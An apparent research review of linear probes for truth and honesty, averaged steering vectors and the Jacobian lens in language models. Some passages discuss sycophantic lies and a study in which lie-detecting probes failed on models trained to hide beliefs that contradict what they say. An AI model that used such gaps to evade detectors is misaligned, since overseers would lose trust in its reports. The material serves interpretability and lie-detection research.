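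Marks and Tegmark also tested causal transfer by steering LLaMA-2-13B while it judged Spanish translations. They steered along the difference in means between true and false "larger than" statements. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model calls false translations true as confidently as it does true ones. The direction scored 0.71 for changing judgments from false to true and 0.79 for the reverse. The direction from a logistic probe trained on the same statements scored only 0.28 and 0.27. But a difference in means between likely and unlikely text with no factual content scored 0.70 and 0.54. Truth and text probability had a correlation of 0.95 among these translations, so some of the steering effect could come from a direction for plausible text.

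### Seven question-answering datasets

Azizian and colleagues built their matrix from seven datasets: three of general trivia (TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA), one of reading comprehension, one of biology and two of mathematical word problems. Their main results are for the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B. They found similar results for a Llama and a Phi model, and at 75% of the models' depth. Probes transferred between the trivia datasets but mostly failed to transfer between trivia, biology and mathematics.

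Most cosines between probes were below 0.5, but the probes for TriviaQA and NQ had a cosine above 0.7 and transferred well. Over all pairs, the correlation was 0.59 between the cosine and how close a transferred probe came to the test task's own probe, so the cosine accounts for about a third of the variation in transfer (0.59² ≈ 0.35). Ying and colleagues attribute this weak relationship to the use of the ordinary cosine, and the Mahalanobis cosine predicted transfer far better in their own data.

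Azizian and colleagues then trained sparse probes, using a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values that sets most weights to exactly zero. These probes performed about as well as the originals, but most pairs had less than 15% of their nonzero entries in common. I think this low overlap is weak evidence of separate representations on its own, because the residual stream has no privileged basis, and when several entries carry the same information, a sparse probe can keep one and drop the rest almost arbitrarily. Two probes for the same property could therefore use different entries.

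In their most direct test of sharing, they trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh. On every dataset, it performed substantially worse than a probe trained on that dataset itself. A more flexible classifier, in which a network routed each input among 16 small expert networks, did no better.

They also tried to rebuild each task's direction from the others. With θ₁ to θ₆ as the probes for the other six tasks, they restricted the seventh to

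θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α₆θ₆

and chose the six coefficients using the seventh task's own labels. The result was worse than an unrestricted probe, so the best direction for the seventh task lay at least partly outside the space that the other six span. This doesn't rule out a common component. Six probes can each contain part of a shared direction, along with weights that cancel noise specific to their own datasets, and no combination of six coefficients need remove all that cancelling while adding what the new dataset requires.

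A probe trained on all seven datasets at once, however, did only slightly worse than the specialised probes, as did the plain sum of the seven separate probes. Azizian and colleagues take the success of the sum as further evidence that the directions are perpendicular, because they expect overlapping directions to interfere. But directions that overlap with the same sign would reinforce one another, so the result is also consistent with partial sharing.

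### A probe that works on every dataset

Ying and colleagues replied that poor transfer between pairs of tasks doesn't rule out a general direction. Their probes for five kinds of truth transferred well to one another but reached an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, while a probe trained on all the data did well on every kind.

Ying and colleagues also included a dataset designed to separate truth from honesty. The prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A false statement then follows the user's instructions, so they label the true statements as lies. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth. Most of that failure seems to come from the reversed labels, because the probe had apparently learned to recognise true statements and score them as lies.

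The jointly trained probe also worked on this dataset, so it can't be measuring only the truth of statements. It has to score a true statement as honest in an ordinary prompt and as a lie after the instruction to be dishonest. In the notation used for negation, with p now standing for the kind of prompt, the label is τp and the useful direction is s instead of g.

A probe can work on every task it was trained on even if the tasks share no direction. Suppose truth in task A changes only the first entry of the activation, from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), and truth in task B changes only the second, from (0, −1) to (0, 1). A probe trained on A has the direction (1, 0) and gives every example of B the same score, so its AUROC on B is 0.5. A probe trained on B also has an AUROC of 0.5 on A. But a probe trained on both tasks has the direction (1, 1) and classifies both perfectly. Such a combination can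 easily exist when activations have thousands of dimensions and there are only a few tasks.

### Stratified nullspace projection

Ying and colleagues extended iterative nullspace projection to separate general from specific directions. In the original method, which they used to find their five perpendicular truth directions, they trained a probe, projected its direction out of the activations, and repeated the process.

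Their stratified version removes the most general information first:

1. Train on all the datasets together and project out the resulting direction. Repeat this several times. These are the general directions.
2. Do the same for smaller groups of datasets, such as definitional, empirical and fictional statements.
3. Train on a single dataset using what is left. These are the specific directions.

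The first general direction classified every dataset well, with accuracies from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a scenario about concealing insider trading. The specific directions mostly worked on their own dataset and were close to chance on the others.

The toy example shows that stratified projection can produce both general and specific directions from tasks with nothing in common. Step 1 would identify (1, 1) as a general direction. Projecting it out turns a true example of A into (0.5, −0.5) and a true example of B into (−0.5, 0.5), so the next probe for A would point along (1, −1) and reverse on B. With many such tasks, the reversal would be much weaker and hard to distinguish from chance. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general directions may be superpositions of specific ones.

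Their stronger evidence for sharing is that probes transfer well between the five kinds of truth, which the toy example can't reproduce. In an erasure experiment, they removed all the linear information about one kind of truth, then retrained the probes for the others. The new probes still worked on their own datasets but now failed on some of the other datasets, and which datasets they failed on depended on which kind of truth had been removed. This suggests that many directions are shared by several kinds of truth but not by all of them.

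### Sycophancy after post-training, and steering

Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat model, seems to have moved the representation of sycophantic lies further from that of other falsehoods. In the base versions of Llama's 70- and 8-billion-parameter models, probes trained on factual, logical, fictional and definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 and 0.59, respectively. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison is only a correlation, and in two pairs of Qwen models the difference appeared only when the researchers used a much stronger penalty on large probe weights.

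In the steering test, the general direction did worse than most of the specific ones. The test used 1,024 factual questions and measured the gap between the log-probability Llama-8B gave to the right answer and the one it gave to a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along specific directions widened this gap by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. Both effects are tiny, multiplying the odds of the right answer against the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93. The questions also favour directions built from factual datasets. The direction specific to sycophancy did more harm than the general one, so some of the general direction's poor result may come from the sycophancy data in its training set.

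### Difficulty and instructions

Even among statements about cities, a truth direction can stop working when a statement takes more steps to check. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on these had an AUROC of 0.82 on new ones, compared with 0.57 for a probe trained on similar statements that list only two cities, which a model can check without counting. Both kinds of statement rely on city locations the model has learned, so missing knowledge can't explain the failure, but the greater length of the five-city statements might.

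Results on equations with several operations are weaker evidence about whether tasks share directions. Probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. But with one of the prompts, even a probe trained on the three-operation equations scored only 0.59, so there was little signal for any probe to detect.

Simple equations gave the best evidence of a shared direction. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on equations like "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on three sets of statements about cities, including negated ones. When the prompt included an instruction to judge each statement, the average rose to 1.00. Probes trained on two-operation equations transferred weakly to the city statements without this instruction but reached 0.96 with it.

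The same instruction changed the directions themselves. For simple facts about cities, the probe trained with the question "Is the following correct?" before the statement was almost perpendicular to the one trained without it, and transfer from the plain statements dropped sharply at some layers. Probes trained with differently worded instructions were closely aligned. Whether the prompt included a request for a judgement apparently mattered more than the wording of the request.

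### Correctness directions from fifty questions

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, studied multiple-choice answers, which are closer to statements the model reads than to answers it produces. They gave five small models a question followed by one candidate answer at a time, and took the activation at the last token, scaled to length one. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one. They averaged these differences to get the correctness direction, then chose the candidate whose activation had the largest dot product with it.

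Subtracting the activation for an empty answer instead produced a direction that mostly encoded whether any answer was present. In the three smallest models, choosing answers with this direction worked less well than choosing them by the models' own probabilities.

They computed such directions for ARC (school science questions), MMLU biology and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). No pair of directions had a cosine above 0.31 in any model, and most cosines were below 0.17 in absolute value. They then applied the ARC direction to other tasks.

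| Test task | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (source of the direction) | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
| MMLU biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| MMLU world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| HellaSwag | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, using its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

*Change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the candidate that the model itself finds most probable. Figures from Armstrong and colleagues.*

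Armstrong and colleagues argue that the cosines explain this pattern, but the fit seems poor to me. In the Qwen model, the ARC and biology directions had a cosine below 0.16, yet the ARC direction gained almost as much on biology as on ARC. In Gemma, the ARC direction was closer to the TruthfulQA direction (0.30) than to the biology direction (0.25), but it transferred much better to biology. Noise may be part of the reason, since MMLU provides only 10 to 30 examples per subject for computing a direction, and the biology direction gained nothing on its own task in Qwen. Its low cosine with the ARC direction could largely reflect a bad estimate.

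The losses on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most natural continuation of a passage, should also be compared with the diagonal. HellaSwag's own direction raised the score by 6 points in Qwen but lowered it by 5 in Gemma and 16 in Llama. The ARC direction did 10 to 17 points worse than HellaSwag's own, so it did not transfer, but some of the loss in Gemma and Llama comes from using this method on HellaSwag at all.

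The ARC direction stopped working when the model generated the candidate answers itself. Armstrong and colleagues generated five answers to each trivia question and used the direction to choose among them. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for choosing a correct answer whenever there was one. They attribute the failure to the change from short answers to full sentences. The switch to self-generated answers could matter as much, since a model already rates its own wrong answers as plausible.

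### Whether the results conflict

Azizian and colleagues describe the geometries of truth as "irreconcilable", while Ying and colleagues report directions that work everywhere. Their measurements conflict much less than their conclusions. Both teams found good transfer within some groups of tasks and almost none between other pairs. Both also found that a probe trained on all the tasks together performed nearly as well as specialised probes. The toy example with two perpendicular tasks would produce both the failed transfer and the successful joint probe.

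The two studies also measured different things. Ying and colleagues mostly used prewritten true and false statements, and Azizian and colleagues used the model's own right and wrong answers. Results on arithmetic suggest that this difference matters a great deal. Azizian and colleagues found that probes for the correctness of answers to word problems did not carry over to trivia, whereas Poulis and colleagues found that probes for the truth of simple equations carried over almost perfectly to facts about cities. Both tested Llama 3.1 8B at about three quarters of its depth, so neither the model nor the layer can explain the contrast. Difficulty may also contribute, because word problems are harder than one-step equations.

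Training on many tasks and testing on a new one would distinguish a shared direction from a combination of separate ones. Azizian and colleagues ran this test for correctness with six training datasets, and transfer was poor. Ying and colleagues' factual probes did poorly on sycophantic lies, even in base models. However, six training datasets may be too few. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% accuracy on new data, but training on more than 40 datasets gave robust transfer.

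I think models use the same truth direction across simple statements that they can check easily, at least from the middle layers on. The evidence that they also use one direction for the correctness of their own answers is much weaker. A joint probe's success on its training tasks adds little evidence for either claim, and it gives little assurance that the probe would detect a kind of lie that nobody has collected examples of yet.

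Tests of lie detectors support the same conclusion. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested two activation probes on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. The probes had worked better in more capable models when a prompt asked for the lies, but their performance dropped sharply on the trained models. One possible cause, discussed on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, is that researchers often train detectors on lies written for the model instead of lies it chose to tell, so the detectors learn the wrong features. This can't fully explain the results of Ying and colleagues, because their probes for prewritten statements transferred to some lies that the model had produced itself.

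### Machine-written text as a contrast

Linear probes can transfer well. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3-8B's activations to distinguish human from machine writing. They used four benchmarks, each with four subsets that differed in subject, language, generating model or writing task. Probes trained on one subset and tested on the others in the same benchmark had average AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.99, depending on the test subset. Ten to a hundred training examples were enough for nearly the best performance.

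The probes' directions were very similar within each benchmark and moderately similar between benchmarks. Some of the similarity within a benchmark may come from how it was built, since subsets on different subjects can contain text from the same generators. Quaremba and colleagues caution that their results don't establish a universal direction. Still, machine writing probably leaves traces throughout a passage, whatever its subject, and the label means the same thing in every dataset. For truth, the model has to work out each label from the content, and researchers have not always agreed on what the label is.

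## Averaging directions and checking what the average keeps

Averaging several directions keeps what they share and mostly cancels what is peculiar to each. A sum points the same way as an average, and the plain sum of Azizian and colleagues' seven truth probes did only slightly worse than the specialised probes. The Jacobian lens applies the same idea to matrices.

### How much of each direction survives

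Suppose each of K tasks gives a direction that is the sum of a shared vector s and a task-specific vector of length ε. Averaging the directions leaves s unchanged. If the task-specific vectors are perpendicular to one another, their sum has length √K·ε, so their average has length ε/√K. With 100 tasks, that is a tenth of their original length.

In practice nobody knows s, but the cosines between the directions are enough to work out how closely the average resembles its members. Let v₁, …, v_K be directions of length one with average m, and let c be the mean cosine over all pairs. Multiplying out the squared length of the sum gives K terms equal to 1 and K(K − 1) terms that average c, so

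‖m‖² = (1 + (K − 1)c) / K.

The dot products of the members with m average m·m, which is ‖m‖². Dividing by the length of m turns them into cosines, so the mean cosine between a member and the average is

‖m‖² / ‖m‖ = √((1 + (K − 1)c) / K).

With c = 0.1 and K = 100, this is √0.109, or 0.33. Adding more directions hardly changes it, because it levels off at √0.1, about 0.32.

An average can closely match the shared direction and still look little like any single task's direction. If the K = 100 directions each consist of a shared component and an independent part, and the shared component makes up a fraction c = 0.1 of each direction's squared length, the cosine between the average and the shared direction is √(Kc / (1 + (K − 1)c)), or 0.96.

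### Leaving out the tested item

The formula gives a positive cosine even when the directions have nothing in common, because the average contains each member. With c = 0 and K = 100, each member has a cosine of 0.1 with the average, while a new, unrelated direction has a cosine of 0. More generally, a new direction's dot product with m is c on average, so its typical cosine with m is c/‖m‖.

| Mean pairwise cosine | Directions averaged | Cosine for a member | Cosine for a new direction |
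|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

*Values from the two formulas.*

The bias is worst for small sets, which are common when each direction comes from a whole task. Leaving vₖ out of the average removes the bias and takes little computation, because the average of the rest is (Km − vₖ)/(K − 1). This comparison fails if the researcher first subtracts the overall average from every direction. The resulting directions add up to zero, so each one points exactly opposite to the average of the rest, and every leave-one-out cosine is −1.

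When testing an average direction, leaving out one question is not enough if similar questions remain in the average. Suppose there are ten topics with ten questions each. The directions for two questions have a cosine of 0.5 if they share a topic and 0 otherwise. A left-out question then has a cosine of 0.19 with the average of the other 99, all of it due to the nine questions on its own topic. Leaving out the whole topic gives 0, which is the right figure for using the average on new topics. The same applies to paraphrases of one question and to tasks that share a prompt template.

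Real tasks can divide in this way. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares steering vectors for four cues, hints planted in a prompt that may sway a model's answer. In Gemma 3 12B, the cosines between the vectors for three of the cues were 0.49 to 0.82, but the vector for the fourth did not align with them. An average over many questions with the first three cues could pass every leave-one-question-out test and still fail on the fourth cue. However, each vector came from the layer that suited its cue, and a low cosine between vectors from different layers is hard to interpret.

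### Directions that oppose each other

Suppose 60 of 100 directions are u and the other 40 are −u. Their average is 0.2u. Scaling it to length one gives u, which hides the disagreement. Steering along u then pushes the activation the wrong way in 40% of cases.

The average's length before scaling, 0.2, is an ambiguous warning sign. An average of 100 directions also has length 0.2 if every direction has a cosine of 0.2 with it, and that average points somewhat the right way for all of them. Only the individual cosines show whether the average reflects this weak agreement or a split with 60 values of 1 and 40 of −1. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which steers a network that generates particle-physics data, cites the same kind of cancellation as a reason to consider the spread of responses as well as their mean.

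The first principal component is an alternative to the mean. It is the axis with the largest sum of squared dot products with the directions. Squaring removes the sign, so opposed directions reinforce each other instead of cancelling. In the example, the component is u and accounts for all of the directions' squared length. The signs of the dot products show the 60–40 split. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, sets the component's sign so that positive examples score higher on average than negative ones.

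The first principal component can omit something that every direction shares. Suppose half the directions are (0.6, 0.8) and half are (0.6, −0.8). Their mean, (0.6, 0), has a cosine of 0.6 with all of them. The second entry contributes more of each direction's squared length (0.64 against 0.36), so the first principal component is (0, 1), which has a cosine of 0.8 with half the directions and −0.8 with the rest.

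Standard principal component analysis makes this worse because it subtracts the mean before finding components. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues tested this on eight concepts in Gemma 3 27B in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026). They computed a mean direction for each question, subtracted the average over questions, and steered along the first component of what remained. That component had a cosine of only 0.04 to 0.12 with the ordinary average. Steering scores, which combine expression of the concept with coherence on a 0 to 100 scale, fell by 18.8 points on average.

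One of the recipes in *EasySteer* avoids the problem by subtracting each pair's midpoint from both of its activations. This leaves half the difference between them, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the data already have a mean of zero and subtracting the mean changes nothing.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a mathematical argument for the mean. If Δ is the difference between the activations in a pair and m is the average of these differences, then for any vector v

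E‖Δ − v‖² = E‖Δ − m‖² + ‖m − v‖².

So v = m is the single shift that brings the activations of negative examples closest to those of their positive partners, in mean squared distance. It does not necessarily have the largest effect on the model's output.

Im and Li also steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model towards seven behaviours on questions with two possible answers. Accuracy at producing the desired answer averaged 75% for the mean difference, 53% for the first principal component of the differences and 57% for a classifier's weights. But the vectors differed in length as well as direction, because Im and Li kept the mean difference at its natural length but scaled the principal component to length one and multiplied it by at most 3. On every behaviour, a principal component of the activations, scaled the same way, gave the desired answer almost exactly the same average probability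 as this one, which would happen if both vectors were too short to affect the answers much.

### Clusters and pooled data

If directions fall into groups, a researcher can average each group separately. Robertson and colleagues used five pairs of prompts per concept, with one prompt in each pair encouraging a behaviour and the other discouraging it. At each layer, they kept only the largest set of pairs whose directions all had cosines above 0.7 with one another. For the concept "hallucinating", this selection raised the best steering score in Gemma 2 2B by 3.2 points. In Gemma 3 27B, it lowered scores for the same concept by 1.3 points on average at matched settings. Based on a short trial run, the method was recommended for only 6 of their 60 combinations of model and concept.

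Dropping the minority also assumes that the minority is wrong, and a 60–40 split isn't enough evidence of that. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) instead keeps a separate steering vector for each pair of source and target clusters, so it can steer different activations differently.

Another option is to pool all the examples and compute one direction from them. When every task has equal numbers of positive and negative examples and all tasks are the same size, the pooled difference in means is exactly the average of the tasks' differences in means. Imbalance adds something else. Suppose task A has 90 positive and 10 negative examples, and task B has 10 positive and 90 negative. If d_A and d_B are the tasks' differences in means, and a and b are the midpoints between their class means, the pooled difference is

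0.5d_A + 0.5d_B + 0.8(a − b).

The last term separates task A from task B and is unrelated to the property of interest. It can easily be the longest of the three.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measures a similar effect. For ten concepts, it compares vectors computed from data with a natural mix of topics with vectors computed from data in which about 90% of examples came from one group of topics. One method subtracts a grand mean from the concept's average activation. With the skewed data, its vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the component along the topic direction raised the score to 0.583.

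A logistic probe trained on pooled data can also cancel noise, and it can combine directions that the tasks do not share, as in the earlier example of two perpendicular truth tasks. Logistic probes and mean differences sometimes give similar directions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports average cosines between the two of 0.94 to 0.99 for compassion in two models and for honesty in Llama, but 0.80 for honesty in Qwen.

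### Length as a hidden weight

Averaging vectors without rescaling them weights each one's direction by its length. If nine vectors of length 1 point along u and one vector of length 10 points along a perpendicular direction w, the average is 0.9u + w, which is closer in direction to w than to u. Scaling every vector to length 1 first gives 0.9u + 0.1w, whose cosine with u is 0.99.

Robertson and colleagues found that a few of the difference vectors for a Golden Gate Bridge concept in Gemma 3 27B were about ten times as long as the rest. Scaling every vector to length one before averaging raised the best steering score by 6.5 points. Across 20 concepts, this scaling improved the score for 12 and never lowered it by more than a point. They don't recommend it for Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.3 70B, where lengths varied less.

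A vector may be short because the two classes hardly differ on that task. Its direction is then mostly noise, and rescaling it to the same length as the others gives it equal weight in the average. A low cosine similarity between vectors computed from two halves of the task's data (the split-half cosine) can identify such cases before averaging.

A robust average limits the influence of outlying examples, but it only partly corrects for contaminated data, because examples no longer look like outliers when enough of them share the same wrong direction. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) mixes examples of one behaviour into the data for another. Robust averaging restored much of the steering vector's lost length, but left its angle about as far off as plain averaging did. In one case with two correlated behaviours, it moved the vector closer to the contaminating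 behaviour.

### Agreement and reliable steering

A steering vector for a single behaviour is usually an average. In contrastive activation addition, the most common method, a researcher computes a forced-answer difference like Armstrong's for each of many questions, replacing "Yes" with the answer that shows the behaviour, and averages these differences. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) investigated whether agreement among the differences predicts how reliably the average steers.

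Braun built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using layer 13 of 32 and 250 questions per behaviour. The behaviours included preferring a small reward now to a larger one later and being willing to manipulate people. Braun then added each vector to the activations on 500 new questions and measured the change in the logit of the desired answer minus the logit of the other answer.

The average change was positive, but steering made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. For the six behaviours that steered best, the logit gap rose by an average of 2.1 to 3.2, depending on how Braun wrote the training prompts, and it moved the wrong way on 10–23% of questions. For the six worst, it moved the wrong way on about half. Opposed directions are one possible cause. Another, which Tan and colleagues reported in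 2024, is that models are biased towards particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B".

Behaviours whose differences had higher cosines with their average showed larger effects and had fewer questions that steering moved the wrong way, and both correlations were statistically significant. According to the lengths Braun reports, a typical difference was about twice as long as the average of all the differences for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. Since the differences within a behaviour had fairly similar lengths, the formula for ‖m‖ implies that the typical cosine with the average was about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and less than 0.25 for the least. The mean cosine between two questions' differences would then be about 0.25 for the most steerable behaviours and less than 0.06 for the least, so even when a behaviour steers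 well, its differences are only weakly aligned on average.

Part of the link between agreement and effect size comes from vector length. Averaging vectors that disagree gives a shorter vector, and Braun added each average at its own length, so behaviours with low agreement also received a smaller push. The share of questions that move the wrong way is better evidence, because changing the size of a small push doesn't change the sign of its effect.

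Braun also checked how many questions are needed for a stable average. For most behaviours, an average of 100 differences had a cosine above 0.9 with the average of all 500. But the 100 were among the 500, so even unrelated differences would have given a cosine of about √(100/500), or 0.45. A cosine of 0.9 requires a mean pairwise cosine of only about 0.03 between the individual differences, so a stable average is weak evidence that they point in similar directions.

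High agreement can also have a trivial cause. Some of Braun's training prompts began with an instruction for or against the behaviour and left out the answer. For most behaviours, the average of just ten differences from these prompts had a cosine above 0.95 with the full average, probably because the same instruction appeared before every question and affected every difference in the same way. These vectors steered no more reliably than the others, but Braun tested all the vectors on prompts without instructions, which may have put these ones at a disadvantage.

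The thesis covers one fairly old model and only multiple-choice questions, as does the paper it extends, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025). *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) confirmed the relationship between agreement and steerability in six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, using 38 multiple-choice datasets. The correlation was 0.63 to 0.82, depending on the model. In most models, the squared length of the average divided by the variance within the classes predicted steerability slightly better than agreement did.

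Bhattarai and Alhanai also simulated activations with a known true direction. Agreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how closely the average matched the true direction, which supports the idea that steering fails when averaging misses the right direction. They measure steerability as the change in the logit gap per unit of steering strength, so longer vectors also tend to score higher.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a correlation of −0.045 between the separation of positive and negative examples and the success of steering across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. This seems to contradict the previous point, but they measured the size of the separation, which can be large even when its direction varies between examples. When they used more examples, the average difference became shorter but steered better. This fits the averaging formula and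 is what we would expect if the extra examples cancel noise.

Robertson and colleagues offer a more substantial challenge, arguing that low agreement often makes a good intervention harder to find without ruling it out. They searched over layers and steering strengths for 20 concepts in three models, scoring open-ended text. In Gemma 3 27B, every concept scored at least 74 out of 100 at its best setting. Agreement was useful for choosing layers, since limiting the search to the 15 layers with the highest agreement cut the trials needed to get close to the best score from 13.7 to 8.2.

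They also found that, even after search, concepts whose directions changed more from question to question had lower best scores, with a correlation of −0.46. Differences between questions accounted for 42% of the variation in direction, differences between prompt pairs for 16%, and combinations of prompt and question for the remaining 42%. Averaging over more prompt wordings would therefore leave much of the disagreement. Braun's results at a single layer and strength probably overstate how many behaviours lack a usable average, but the link between disagreement and worse steering holds in newer models and in free text.

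### A procedure for building and checking an average

1. Choose the layer, token position and sign convention using only some of the topics, and set the other topics aside.
2. Extract one direction per question or task by the same method, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples in each. Check each direction's split-half cosine, and collect more examples where it is low.
3. Scale the directions to length one and average them within each topic. Scale the topic averages to length one and average those, so that a topic with many questions doesn't dominate.
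4. Compute the cosine between each direction and the average of all the other topics. Do the same for control directions built from irrelevant labels.
5. Plot these cosines individually. If many are strongly negative, check the sign convention, then consider separate averages for the groups.
6. Compare the average with the first principal component, computed without subtracting the mean. If they differ a lot, the directions vary more along some other axis than along the one they share.
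7. Use the average as a probe on the topics set aside, and compare its AUROC with that of a pooled probe and of each topic's own direction.
8. If the average is meant for steering, steer with it on those topics at several strengths, alongside random directions of the same length. Report the share of cases that move the wrong way as well as the mean effect.

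## Averaging output gradients over many prompts: the Jacobian lens

Researchers can also average gradients, which, unlike differences in means, need no labelled examples. At the last layer, the gradient of a token's logit is nearly the same for every prompt, but in the middle of a model it can vary a lot. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic averaged these middle-layer gradients over 1,000 prompts. Their method, the Jacobian lens, gives one direction per layer for every token in the vocabulary. They tested whether the direction for a word such as "France" has the same effect in different questions.

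### One direction for every token

Let h(ℓ, t) be the activation at layer ℓ and token position t. A small change to it alters the final activation at the same position and, through attention, at later positions. For each of these positions t′, a Jacobian describes the effect. The lens averages the Jacobians:

J_ℓ = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)],

where E is an average over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and all prompts. The result is one square matrix per layer. Gurnee and colleagues used passages of 128 tokens, similar to the text that models train on. Each passage has 128 × 129 / 2 = 8,256 pairs of positions, so the full average covers about eight million Jacobians. In practice they stop one layer before the last, because including the last layer sometimes made the results noisier.

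Later positions matter because models often retrieve information before they use it. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", several tokens before it would output the word. The reviewer notes that versions of the lens restricted to the current position were only slightly better than the logit lens in Anthropic's tests.

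Let u be a token's row in the unembedding matrix, with the fixed weights of the final rescaling already included. The token's direction, or lens vector, is

v = J_ℓᵀu.

The dot product of a token's vector v with an activation h is v·h = u·(J_ℓh). Apart from the final rescaling, this is the logit the token would get if J_ℓ replaced all the later layers. Sorting the vocabulary by this score puts first the tokens that the activation would make the model more likely to say, on average over contexts. Adding v to an activation steers the model towards saying that token.

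### What survives the average

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to mention a concept with whatever that prompt uses the concept for. Gurnee and colleagues average over prompts to isolate the general tendency. For example, if the gradients of the logit for "France" are (1, 0.8) in one prompt and (1, −0.8) in another, their cosine similarity is 0.22, but their average, (1, 0), has a cosine of 0.78 with each.

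The average is also the best single direction for steering both prompts, as measured by the mean change in the logit. A step of length one along (1, 0) raises the logit by 1 in each prompt. An equal step along (1, 0.8) raises it by 1.28 in one prompt and 0.28 in the other, a mean of 0.78. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gives the general argument. For small steps, the mean change in the logit is the dot product of the step with the mean gradient, so among steps of equal length, one along the mean gradient raises the logit most on average.

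The second entry of the toy gradients averages to zero, even though the corresponding activation coordinate affects the logit in both prompts. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) analyses a similar case, with one direction that has the same effect in every context and another whose effect changes sign. Averaging keeps only the first direction, regardless of how much the activations vary along it. If their variance is 0.01 along the first direction and 1 along the second, every lens vector points along the first, which accounts for about 1% of the total variance. Lens vectors can therefore differ greatly from the directions in which activations vary most. The lens can also miss a feature entirely if later layers use it in opposite ways in different contexts.

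### Per-relation Jacobians, the logit lens and the tuned lens

Hernandez and colleagues had already averaged Jacobians over a handful of examples of a single relation. For the relation between musicians and their instruments, the resulting linear map takes the model's representation of "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". Their method needs a separate map for each relation, whereas the Jacobian lens uses the same map at a given layer for all contexts.

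The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix, so it assumes that a direction has the same meaning at every layer. The tuned lens instead trains a linear map, plus a constant, to predict the model's final output from each layer. This training rewards any correlation with the output, so if activations that represent "Mars" usually precede the answer "red", the map can learn to predict "red" directly from those activations. A Jacobian describes the effect of a tiny change to the activation, and the reviewer argues that such a change is too small to set off the further steps that lead from "Mars" to "red".

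Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on such a question in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. At successive layers, the Jacobian lens's top-ranked word was "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also produced "Mars" and "red", but gave meaningless fragments before 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% onwards. Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens recovered those steps most reliably, but it was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token through most of the network.

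The comparison is another example of similar directions giving different results. Between about 38% and 58% of the model's depth, the mean cosine similarity between the Jacobian-lens and logit-lens vectors for the same token rose from near zero to around 0.7, but the two lenses rarely agreed on the top-ranked token.

### One swap for different questions

To test whether a lens vector works across questions, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another inside the model. They put the two lens vectors in the columns of a matrix V and found the weights c for which Vc comes closest to the activation h. Exchanging the two weights gives c′, and the new activation is

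h′ = h + V(c′ − c).

If the lens vectors for France and China were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the swap would turn an activation of (3, 1, 4) into (1, 3, 4), or into (−1, 5, 4) at double strength. The part of the activation perpendicular to both vectors, here the third coordinate, stays the same in both cases.

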